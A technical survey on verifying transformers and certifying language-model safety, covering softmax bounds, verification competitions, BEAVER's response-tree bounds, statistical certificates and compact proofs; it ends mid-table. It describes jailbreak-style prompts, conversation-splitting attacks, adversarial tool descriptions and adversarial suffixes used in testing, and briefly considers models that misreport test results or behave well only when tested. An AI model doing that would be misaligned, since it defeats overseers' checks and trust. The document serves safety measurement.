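Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, look for the best mixture of the two planes. Call the planes A and B. The lower of the two is always a valid bound, and it can be written with a ReLU:

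min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B).

Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope α beneath it gives (1 − α)A + αB, which is sound for any α from 0 to 1. α-CROWN tunes the same kind of slope, so the techniques for ReLU networks also apply here. One version of the method, r-BuFFeT, picks A or B by a rule of thumb, while the other, o-BuFFeT, adjusts every α by gradient descent until the proof succeeds.

Liu and colleagues tested r-BuFFeT and o-BuFFeT on ten models that judge whether film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank or business reviews from Yelp are positive. The largest had six layers and roughly 9 million weights, not counting the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words). For each of 1,400 tasks, they changed the embedding of one word and searched for the largest radius they could certify, measured as the sum of the absolute changes. On one-layer models, both methods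 did about as well as Shi's. On six-layer models, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as Shi's, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. On the six-layer film-review model, the average search took 11 seconds with Shi's method, 13 with r-BuFFeT and 974 with o-BuFFeT.

Zonotopes also track shared terms by representing each quantity as a central value plus multiples of noise terms that range from −1 to 1. In the example, q = 1 + e and k = 1 − e, so their product is 1 − e². Since e² lies between 0 and 1, so does the product, and this range is exact. With thousands of noise terms, a product has a term for every pair, so practical tools have to merge terms and lose precision. Gregory Bonaert and colleagues adapted zonotopes to transformers in 2021, and the verifier PyRAT also uses them.

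A related method handles a larger model but does not give a proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures how GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, responds to small changes near a given input, then applies a safety factor to allow for error. With a factor of 1.5 and a radius of 0.002, the paper reports that the predicted next token would stay the same for 54 percent of 50 samples. With a factor of 2, the figure fell to 40 percent, and random sampling and attacks found no wrong answers at any radius tested. Because only testing supports that factor, the result is an estimate, and the word "certified" in the title is misleading.

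### Exact bounds on softmax

Suppose attention averages the values 0, 1 and 2, and each score lies between 0 and ln 2, so each exponential lies between 1 and 2. Each weight then lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Using the lowest weight for both 1 and 2 gives a lower bound of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 on the average. That combination is impossible, because it would leave a weight of 0.6 for the value 0, which is above the maximum of 0.5.

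Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to find the true minimum. Fix every exponential but one, and call that one y. If c is its value, the average has the form

(cy + A)/(y + D),

where A and D come from the other tokens. As y increases, this either rises throughout or falls throughout, so its minimum lies at one end of y's range. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations of endpoints for K tokens. But raising a token's score pulls the average towards its value, so at the minimum the smallest values have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. It is enough to sort the values and try each cut-off. In the example, giving the high score to none, one, two or all three of the tokens produces averages of 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.75.

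For K tokens there are only K + 1 candidates. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges and the values alone. A tighter bound has to use connections that the separate ranges leave out, such as the fact that two scores can't both be high.

The method was added to CROWN and tested on image classifiers with a single attention layer. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.03 is a little under 8/255.

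| Images | Radius | Certified by CROWN | Certified with Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 1s, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten 0s and 1s, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The digit figures count only images that the network classified correctly, while the last two rows count all images. The proportional gains are large, but in every task except the two-digit one, most images remain uncertified. The clothing and CIFAR-10 models also have an ordinary ReLU network after the attention layer, and bounding that part takes a lot of computation. For a similar model of handwritten digits, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN, and the new softmax calculation accounted for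 almost none of the difference.

Softmax isn't always the main source of error, either. On another small model, α-CROWN certified 41.0 percent of images at radius 0.03, compared with 33.7 percent for the new method. At radius 0.05 the new method did better, certifying 16.3 percent compared with 6.7 percent for α-CROWN.

### How small the verified transformers are

The two vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that one has two layers and the other three, with three attention heads each (separate attention calculations within a layer). The designers replaced the usual normalisation with batch normalisation, which after training only scales and shifts its inputs by fixed amounts. The networks classify 59.78 and 62.21 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, fewer than the adversarially trained convolutional networks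 described earlier.

The specifications allow each pixel value to change by 1/255, and the time limit is 100 seconds. Of the 200 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 123, vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. The competition's image generators, which have up to 68 million parameters, include larger transformers but have only five inputs.

Even GPT-2, from 2019, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as these vision transformers. The largest open-weight language models have a trillion or more, over ten million times as many. Language models can also take much longer inputs. One of the vision transformers divides its picture into four patches and the other into 16, while a language model with a 100,000-token input has to compare about five billion pairs of tokens in each attention head. A verifier would need to bound the attention score for each pair, in every head and layer.

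Like other verifiers, these methods don't make a network more capable. Simplifying a transformer so that a verifier can handle it is more likely to make the transformer worse.

### A certified classifier for sentences

The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, avoids the difficulties of attention by leaving the transformer out of the proof. It has two classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are robots. The other deals with medical questions, where bad advice from a chatbot could hurt someone.

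In this benchmark, a transformer called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers. The certificate covers only the classifier that reads the embedding, a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, two outputs and 4,226 parameters.

Marco Casadio and colleagues built the specifications from sentences that the classifier should recognise, such as "Are you a real person?" They made variants of each sentence by changing characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase it. They then drew the smallest box that contained the embeddings of all the variants. The specification requires the classifier to recognise every point in the box.

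α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. So 61 percent of the specifications fail, although Casadio and colleagues had trained the classifiers to resist attacks inside such boxes. It is hard to say how much this matters, because a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding.

But a box is a poor description of a set of sentences. Suppose embeddings had two numbers and a question had two variants, at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them is a square that includes the corner (1, 0), which is far from both. With 30 numbers, a box has about a billion corners, and a few dozen variants can be near very few of those corners. If a sentence with a different meaning falls inside the box, the specification requires the wrong answer for it. A new wording of the original question may fall outside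 the box, where the certificate doesn't apply.

The certificate also adds little to what one can learn about a particular sentence by running the classifier. Checking whether a new sentence falls inside a certified box requires running Sentence-BERT on it, and running the classifier on the result takes almost no extra time. The certificate would be much more useful with a proof that every paraphrase of a certain kind falls inside the box, but that would require bounding Sentence-BERT itself.

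For a small set of paraphrases, one could test them all instead. A ten-word question with five synonyms for each word has about 60 million versions, which a fast computer can get through, but a twenty-word question has nearly four quadrillion. Liu and colleagues suggest combining their verifier with boxes that enclose meaningful substitutes for each word, so that the proof would include the transformer. Their own experiments use a ball around one word's embedding, and they acknowledge that such a ball may contain few real words.

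### Replacing a transformer with an automaton

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting the transformer into a simpler machine so that engineers could prove properties of the text rather than of its embeddings.

They reject training a transformer with a global Lipschitz limit, which caps how fast the output can change anywhere. Such a limit is defined by distances between embeddings, so it has the same trouble with sentences as the boxes in safeNLP. Multiplying the layers' limits together also gives a loose bound. They further object that a strict limit prevents attention from concentrating on one token. To give 99 percent of the weight to one token out of 1,000 whose other scores are equal, its score must lead by about 11.5. A network that can't make scores rise steeply will spread its attention more evenly and may fail at tasks such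 as copying a name from earlier in the text.

That seems a good reason to expect a loss of capability, and it is consistent with LipNeXt's design, which leaves out attention. But it applies only to limits that hold for every input. The methods of Shi and Liu bound a network near a particular input and do not constrain its training.

The machine that Agarwal and colleagues have in mind is a weighted automaton. It has a fixed number of states, r, and an r × r matrix M for each token in the vocabulary. It assigns the text w₁w₂…wₙ the number

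ν M(w₁) M(w₂) … M(wₙ) τ,

where ν and τ are a starting and a finishing vector. With suitable entries, this number is the probability of the text. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

The conversion begins with attention, which computes a weighted average. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, can compute this average from running totals. The next step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the recurrent network's output for that row's beginning followed by that column's ending. A theorem from 1961 shows that the number of states an automaton needs equals the rank of this table, which is the number of independent rows. Approximating the table by one of rank r therefore gives an automaton with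 r states, and Agarwal and colleagues bound its error for texts up to a chosen length.

The size of the table makes this impractical. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so two-token beginnings would need 2.5 billion rows, with as many columns for the endings. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the resources the method needs grow exponentially with length, and they have not tried it on a real transformer.

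The theory is also narrower than the title suggests. It covers only a single attention layer, and the running totals depend on the last token's query, which the recurrent network hasn't yet read when it starts. With one layer, the network could get around this by keeping separate totals for every token in the vocabulary. This doesn't work in a deeper transformer, where the query depends on all the preceding text.

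Agarwal and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether a model's outputs match a given automaton. The test should accept if the distance between the two distributions is below a threshold and reject if it is above. No finite number of samples can guarantee this for distances arbitrarily close to the threshold, so a workable version would need a range of distances near the threshold where either answer is acceptable. Even then, the number of samples would grow almost in proportion to the number of possible texts.

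## Bounding the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer

The proofs in the previous section cover transformers with at most six layers. BEAVER, a verifier from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, computes sound bounds for language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It can do this because it analyzes one prompt at a time, so it can run the network instead of bounding what happens inside it. The response is still uncertain because a language model chooses each token at random, and the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a leaked email address the next time. BEAVER bounds the probability that the response is acceptable.

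### Exploring the tree of responses

One run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token after the prompt and the tokens chosen so far. The probability of a whole response y₁y₂…yₙ to a prompt x is the product

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The possible responses form a tree, with a branch for each choice of token. An oracle, a fixed procedure such as a pattern search or a classifier, labels each finished response as acceptable or not. The goal is to bound the total probability of the acceptable responses. Adding up their probabilities one by one is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁶⁵ responses of 32 tokens.

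Most of these responses are extremely unlikely, however, so a small part of the tree can hold most of the probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calls the ends of the explored branches the frontier. Each end is either a finished response, which the oracle has accepted or rejected, or an unresolved branch. The total probability of the accepted responses is a lower bound on the probability of an acceptable response. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected responses, because every unresolved branch might still lead to acceptable ones. If the accepted responses total 0.7 and the rejected ones 0.2, the remaining 0.1 is unresolved, and the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.7 and 0.8.

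At the start, the frontier is a single empty response with probability 1, and the bounds are 0 and 1. BEAVER then repeats two steps:

- Pick the most probable unresolved branch.
- If it is a finished response, ask the oracle about it. If not, run the model once and add a new branch for each possible next token.

The program stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on forward passes. The bounds are sound after every step, so stopping early only leaves them wider.

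Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files with a shell command. The oracle rejects any response containing certain dangerous commands, such as the one that deletes files. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER needs eight forward passes. By then it has found three acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.58 and one forbidden response with probability 0.09, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.58 and 0.91. No later token can undo a violation, so BEAVER could reject a branch as soon as a forbidden command appears, which would save three passes and lower the upper bound to 0.83.

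Expanding the most probable branch first takes the fewest expansions to reach a given tolerance. A longer response can't be more probable than its beginning, so any method has to expand every unfinished branch whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. To save memory, BEAVER also drops very unlikely tokens, but it counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds stay sound.

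### How often BEAVER certifies a prompt as safe

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three tasks. In the privacy task, the prompt lists five names with email addresses from a public collection of emails from the company Enron, followed by another name. The oracle rejects a response that contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and the oracle applies 64 pattern-matching rules. In the toxicity task, the model continues a text, and the oracle rejects any continuation that the classifier Detoxify scores at 0.5 or more for toxicity. Every request includes a system prompt that pressures the model to comply, so the results describe models under attack, not in everyday use.

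A prompt counts as safe if the model's response is acceptable with a probability of at least 90 percent, and as risky otherwise. If the bounds fall on both sides of 90 percent, the prompt stays open. Each cell gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts out of 300:

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
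| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Overall, BEAVER certified 24 percent of the prompts as safe and 52 percent as risky. It certified 43 percent as safe for privacy and about 14 percent for each of the other tasks. A model's size has little bearing on how hard it is to verify. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, had fewer open prompts on the code task than any other model, and the average code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes.

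The length of the response matters much more. Wadhwa and colleagues cut off responses at 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks (about 12 and 24 English words), and treated the truncated text as complete. Even if a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, the probability of its most likely response falls below a tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens. For a response of 500 tokens, the probability is about 10⁻²³. BEAVER would then stop with almost all of the probability unresolved, unless the oracle could reject branches early. Lowering the tolerance helps only gradually and takes more computation. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, a tolerance a hundred times lower raised the number of safe prompts from 24 to 93, but also raised the average number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126.

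Safety is also harder to certify than danger because a harmless answer can be worded in so many ways. A single insecure line of code may have a large probability, but a refusal can take hundreds of slightly different forms, each too unlikely for BEAVER to examine.

Most products make the model less random than these tests did, by favouring its more likely tokens. With one such setting, BEAVER could certify 189 prompts as safe for Qwen3-4B on code, up from 53, and 234 on toxicity, up from 144. A company can use these higher figures if it controls the settings, but not for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads the model can choose other settings.

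A 90 percent threshold is also very lax for a serious harm, because a model could give a forbidden answer to a "safe" prompt once in every ten attempts. To certify that the chance of harm is below one in a million, BEAVER would have to leave less than a millionth of the probability unresolved. On the code and toxicity tasks, the tokens and branches it drops for speed already account for about 2 percent of the probability.

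The servers that run the models don't compute exactly the same probabilities every time, which is another small weakness of the bounds and one that BEAVER shares with other verifiers. Two runs with identical settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts.

### Whether answers follow the stated reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often judge a model's safety by reading that reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test whether the answer follows the reasoning. For each of ten prompts per task, they sampled 50 chains of reasoning from two models and bounded the probability of an acceptable answer after each chain.

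On toxicity, the answers mostly followed the reasoning. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, the answer was still certifiably risky in 6 of 103 cases for one model and 9 of 301 for the other. On code, the reasoning was a poor predictor of whether the answer would be risky. When the draft code in the reasoning passed the oracle, the answer was still risky in 11 of 49 cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 80 of 164 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

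In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the dangerous line, which the model then wrote in its answer. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss the problem, but these results are not evidence that the models deceive their readers by planning one thing and doing another. Ten prompts per task are also too few for general conclusions about either model.

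### A bound that can show only danger

BEAVER works through the likely responses first, so it can miss a harmful response that the model gives once in ten million attempts. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree but concentrate on branches that look likely to become harmful. They add up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses they find. Any harmful responses they miss would only increase the total, so the sum is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm.

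The search uses patterns in the model's internal activations that tend to accompany harmful text. Nobody has proved that these patterns are reliable. If they aren't, the search wastes time and the bound stays low, but the bound is still valid because the probability of each response found is still correct.

With a budget of only 1,000 tokens per setting, Nazeri and colleagues usually found a lower bound above zero. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses, so its lower bound was zero. The best bounds were about one in a million. Others were as low as 10⁻³⁴. A bound that low proves that a harmful response is possible but has no practical importance, since nobody will run a model 10³⁴ times.

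This method can never certify a prompt as safe. If the search finds nothing, the lower bound is zero, a bound that holds for every model. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. It certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did for both models tested, for example 20 compared with 47 for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity. The comparison favours BEAVER, because a prompt counted as risky only if the probability of a violation was above 10 percent, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for rare violations. Nazeri and colleagues' bound is probably more useful for a company that wants to know whether a very rare failure exists.

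### Guarantees from random samples

Both methods need exact token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for a model behind a commercial interface. Anyone who can query the model can still sample responses and calculate a statistical guarantee, usually with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. The interval gives a range for the model's unknown failure probability p. At 99 percent confidence, it excludes a value of p if, at that value, the chance of at least as many failures as were observed, or the chance of at most that many, would be below 0.5 percent.

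When n samples contain no failures, the calculation is short. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to α/2, where 1 − α is the confidence level, gives the upper limit

p = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

With no failures in 1,000 samples, the upper limit at 99 percent confidence is 1 − 0.005^(1/1000), or about 0.53 percent. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 5.3 million samples with no failures. The method requires no assumptions about the network, but the samples must be drawn independently from the distribution in question.

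On toxicity, Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code the ratio was 1.2, and on privacy the two reached nearly the same verdicts. But the sampling-based verifier added up the exact probabilities of the different responses it drew instead of using Clopper-Pearson, so a repeated response added nothing to its total and an unlikely one added very little.

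A statistical test would have done far better than BEAVER. On the toxicity task, Gemma-3-12B's probability of giving a toxic response averaged at least 68 percent across the prompts. If seven of ten sampled responses are toxic, the Clopper-Pearson method gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 34 percent, well over the 10 percent threshold. Ten responses take at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER used 595 on average (though it kept running after reaching a verdict). BEAVER's advantage is that its bound on a prompt is certain, rather than holding with 95 percent confidence.

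Wadhwa and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They drew 300 prompts at random from a larger collection, verified each with BEAVER, and used Clopper-Pearson to bound the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the privacy prompts and at least 27 percent of the code prompts are risky for every model. For toxicity, the lower bound ranges from 14 percent for Qwen3-4B to 90 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Because open prompts count as not risky, the true share may be above the upper end of the interval, so this certificate also shows danger better than safety. Each collection contains only 4,096 to 10,000 prompts. At the reported speeds, BEAVER could check all the prompts in any one of them in under six hours, which would make the statistical bound unnecessary.

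### Bias, conversations and tools

Researchers from the same group have used Clopper-Pearson intervals to certify several other properties, including bias. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a model's responses to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. They added random prefixes to the prompts, some made from known methods of getting around safety training, and bounded the probability that a detector finds no bias in the responses. Each interval used 50 samples and had 95 percent confidence. With one kind of prefix, the average interval on prompts about professions was 80 to 96 percent for GPT-4 and 22 to 42 percent for Mistral-7B. Without a prefix, almost all of GPT-4's responses were unbiased.

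Even if all 50 samples are unbiased, the lower end of the interval is only about 93 percent, so no model can get a better guarantee with this sample size. The detector is a bigger problem because it agreed with human judgement in 76 percent of cases, and the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the detector's mistakes.

Conversations are harder to certify, because a user can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that at least one response in a random conversation gives away dangerous information. For each of 68 dangerous goals, the researchers built a set of 100 related questions and drew random sequences from it. In some of their distributions, each question is similar to the one before. In another, the choice of the next question depends on whether the model refused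 the last one. They estimated each interval for the probability from 50 conversations, with GPT-4o judging the responses.

In the cybercrime scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 did worst on one of the four distributions, where its median interval was 72 to 94 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on that same distribution, with an interval of 3 to 21 percent, compared with 20 to 47 percent on two others. In the chemical and biological scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4's interval was 0.1 to 11 percent on all four distributions. The differences between models are large enough to be informative, but a certificate also depends heavily on the distribution.

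Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, studied how an agent chooses a tool, such as a program that books flights, from a large pool. *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks* describes the method, in which a simulated attacker adds tools with misleading descriptions and revises them in response to the agent's earlier choices. One summary of Yeon and colleagues' work reports that the lower bound on correct choices drops near zero under some attacks. A lower bound can be low merely because it is loose, so this result alone doesn't prove that agents are fragile. Another version of the summary gives stronger evidence, an upper bound of about 20 percent on the probability of a correct choice.

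Like any statistical guarantee, these certificates hold only for the distribution the samples came from. Wang and colleagues' questions came from three language models, but a determined person can spend weeks writing new ones and keeping those that work. A low failure rate on such a distribution is therefore weak evidence of safety, although a high rate is strong evidence of danger because it means that even randomly sampled inputs cause failures. The certificate for tools is also limited to the choice of tool, so an agent could still pick the right tool and use it to delete the wrong files.

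### Guarantees from changing the system

A developer can also get a guarantee by adding a safety check to the model. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed an early example, erase-and-check, in 2023. It defends against attackers who add text to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises the request as harmful. The simplest version handles text added at the end. The system runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It refuses if the filter rejects any of these versions.

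If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the versions the filter checks is the original request. The system therefore refuses any request that the filter would have rejected without the added tokens. This guarantee is deterministic, covers a huge number of prompts, and requires no analysis of the network. But it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, and it depends on the filter recognizing the original request as harmful.

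Checking many versions of each prompt also makes the system less useful, because the filter could wrongly reject any version of a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly rejected 1 percent of texts and its errors were independent, a system that checked 21 versions would refuse 19 percent of harmless prompts. Errors on nearly identical prompts tend to occur together, so the actual share should be lower. Covering text inserted in the middle requires many more checks. If the inserted block could be up to 20 tokens long and anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the system would have to check about 1,800 versions.

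Domain certification, which Cornelius Emde and colleagues introduced in 2025, is for assistants that should discuss only one subject, such as tax. It adds a small model that has learned only from text on that subject and doesn't see the user's prompt. Write L(y | x) for the probability that the main model gives response y to prompt x, and G(y) for the small model's probability of the same text. The system releases y only if

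L(y | x) ≤ c × G(y),

where c is a limit that the developer chooses, and which may depend on the length of y. If the response fails the test, the system tries again, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer.

On each attempt, the probability that the system produces y and releases it is at most c × G(y). Over T attempts, it is at most T × c × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including any an attacker might write. For example, if the small model gives some off-topic text a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, with c = 10¹⁰ and T = 3, no prompt can make the system release that text with a probability above 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

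This bound covers only one exact text at a time, but a dangerous idea can be worded in countless ways. Bounding them all together requires adding up their probabilities. If the small model gives off-topic texts a total probability of one in a million, the same c and T produce a bound far above 1, which is useless. A smaller c makes the bound tighter but blocks more good answers, especially those that depend heavily on the prompt, such as one that repeats a customer's name and figures. The small model gives such answers a low probability because it doesn't use the prompt. The method therefore suits a narrow assistant much better than a general one.

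Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such additions do not protect a model once its weights are public, because anyone can run the model without them. For a model on a company's own servers, domain certification gives the broadest guarantee of the methods discussed here, because the others cover only particular prompts, limited disguises or an average over a distribution.

### How much of alignment an oracle can capture

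Each of these guarantees concerns the verdict of some automatic judge, and people care about actual harm. The two are related by

P(harm) ≤ P(the oracle rejects) + P(harm, but the oracle accepts).

BEAVER and Clopper-Pearson intervals bound only the first term on the right. This hardly matters when the first term is large, as in most of the results above, provided the oracle doesn't reject too many harmless responses. But if a future model's rejected responses had a total probability below one in a million, most of the remaining risk would probably come from harmful responses that the oracle fails to reject, and the certificate would not bound their probability.

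The existing oracles have obvious blind spots. The code oracle only recognises known patterns of insecure code, so it would miss a new kind of flaw. The privacy oracle can't distinguish an address the model memorised from one it guessed from the format of the five examples. The toxicity oracle depends on an arbitrary cut-off, though in an earlier test with 318 prompts, moving it from 0.4 to 0.8 changed the number of risky prompts for any one model by at most 42. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks use the same oracles and so share the problem. This is a fair defence of BEAVER as a measurement method, but it doesn't make the certificate a proof of safety.

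Harm can also build up over several responses that each look acceptable. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation and proposes scoring the whole conversation instead of each response separately. In principle, a certificate could use an oracle that evaluates entire conversations. Wang and colleagues' judge checks whether a single response gives the answer away, so it could miss an answer spread over five responses. BEAVER currently handles only 32 tokens, far too few for a conversation.

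The most important failures of alignment may be invisible in the text. The sentence "I ran all the tests and they passed" is identical whether it is true or a lie, so an oracle that reads only the response can't distinguish the two cases. It also can't detect why a model behaves well, so a model that is harmless only on prompts that look like tests would get excellent certificates on test prompts. An oracle works best for harms that are recognisable from the text alone, such as a password or the instructions for a weapon. Capable models make some of these dangers worse, but such harms are a small part of what people mean by alignment.

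### Whether measuring a model adds capability

Like other verifiers, BEAVER and sampling leave the weights unchanged, but their results could influence the next model. The same kind of certificate also applies to abilities. *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* bounds the probability that a model correctly answers questions of a given kind, and reports that larger models do better. BEAVER accepts any deterministic oracle, including one that checks whether a program works. A developer could use either method to choose between training runs, but developers already have plenty of benchmarks, and a guaranteed interval around a score would rarely change their decision.

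The more direct use is to train against harm, and Nazeri and colleagues suggest retraining a model on the harmful responses their search finds. This would mainly affect safety, though the list of responses would also help someone who wanted the harmful text. Erase-and-check and domain certification block some good answers and add computation, so if they change a system's usefulness, they lower it. Certificates could also lead to wider deployment, but those produced so far mostly show unfavorable results.

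## Using an understanding of a network's workings to shorten proofs about it

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN apply the same procedure to every network, regardless of what it has learned, and BEAVER runs a model without analysing its weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed shortening proofs by first working out how the network solves its task. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover the algorithm that training has produced in a network's weights. If they find the right one, they should be able to prove that the network is accurate without running it on every input. These proofs cover all possible inputs instead of a small region around one of them, but so far they exist only for tiny networks.

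### Proof length and tightness

Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument shows that a certain program, given the weights of any network of the right design, returns a number no higher than that network's true accuracy. The calculation runs the program on a particular network, which gives a sound lower bound on its accuracy (up to rounding, which Gross and colleagues left for later work). Because the calculation is far longer than the argument, they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. A proof's tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

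The longest proof, called brute force, consists of running the network on every input, which gives its exact accuracy. The shortest shows only that accuracy can't be below zero, which takes no calculation. Between these, running an accurate network on a tenth of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong guarantees an accuracy of about 10 percent. Understanding how the network works is useful if it gives a better guarantee than this partial check for the same amount of calculation.

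A proof's length measures only the work of checking it, not the time people or programs spend studying the network to find it.

### A transformer that picks the largest number

The main test case is a transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. It has one attention layer with a single head, no ReLU layer, no normalisation and about 8,300 parameters. Training used fewer than 2.5 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, yet the trained networks average 99.92 percent accuracy across all of them. Checking every input by brute force takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion), and Gross and colleagues found this feasible only for lists of up to four numbers.

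The network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, almost regardless of their positions or the last number in the list. In the input 12, 30, 27, 5, the 30 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 27. Copying fails only for numbers below about 7, and roughly one input in 10,000 contains only such numbers. The largest number is harder to pick out when others are close to it, so in 30, 29, 29, 29, the 30 gets only just over half of the attention.

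### Replacing enumeration with worst cases

The first shortcut avoids checking every mixture of numbers. Suppose the largest number is 30, the last is 12, and the other two are 7 and 19. The network is right if no wrong answer scores higher than 30. Attention takes a weighted average, so each number in the list adds its own term to a wrong answer's lead over 30, and the network is right if the terms add up to less than zero. (Multiplying the average by the total weight, which is positive, doesn't change its sign.) Write F for the terms from 30 and 12, and g(a) for the term from one copy of a. Leaving positions aside,

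F + g(7) + g(19) = ½[F + 2g(7)] + ½[F + 2g(19)].

If the network is right with two 7s and with two 19s, both brackets are negative for every wrong answer, so it is also right with one of each. The program therefore checks only lists with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the least favourable order for each. That leaves about 179,000 cases. Each case takes little compute, because the program multiplies the weight matrices together once and then looks up the results.

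The number of operations this proof takes grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which here is 64 numbers. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31 percent. Using the same number of operations to run the network on individual inputs would guarantee about 0.00002 percent. The proof also requires surprisingly little insight into the network. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast interview, Gross told Filan that it is enough to know that the network finds its answer by attending to a single number.

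A shorter proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by using the fact that attention grows with size. If every other number is at least some gap below the largest, those numbers get little attention, and the program can treat each as doing the most harm that any number that small could do. The gap is usually between 1 and 5. The proof counts inputs with a smaller gap as wrong, and these make up about 6.9 percent of inputs on the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely. Finding the best gaps by the obvious method takes longer than brute force, but that is part of the search for a proof, so it doesn't add to the proof's length.

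Taking worst cases separately can also make a bound much looser, as interval arithmetic does when two terms depend on the same input. Moving the part that the two terms share from one to the other before taking the minimums tightens the bound. This raised the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation.

The next simplification concerns the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The table is close to rank one, meaning that each entry is roughly a number for its row times a number for its column. A proof can calculate this simple pattern exactly and bound what remains. These are the average results for the 151 networks that read four numbers:

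| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
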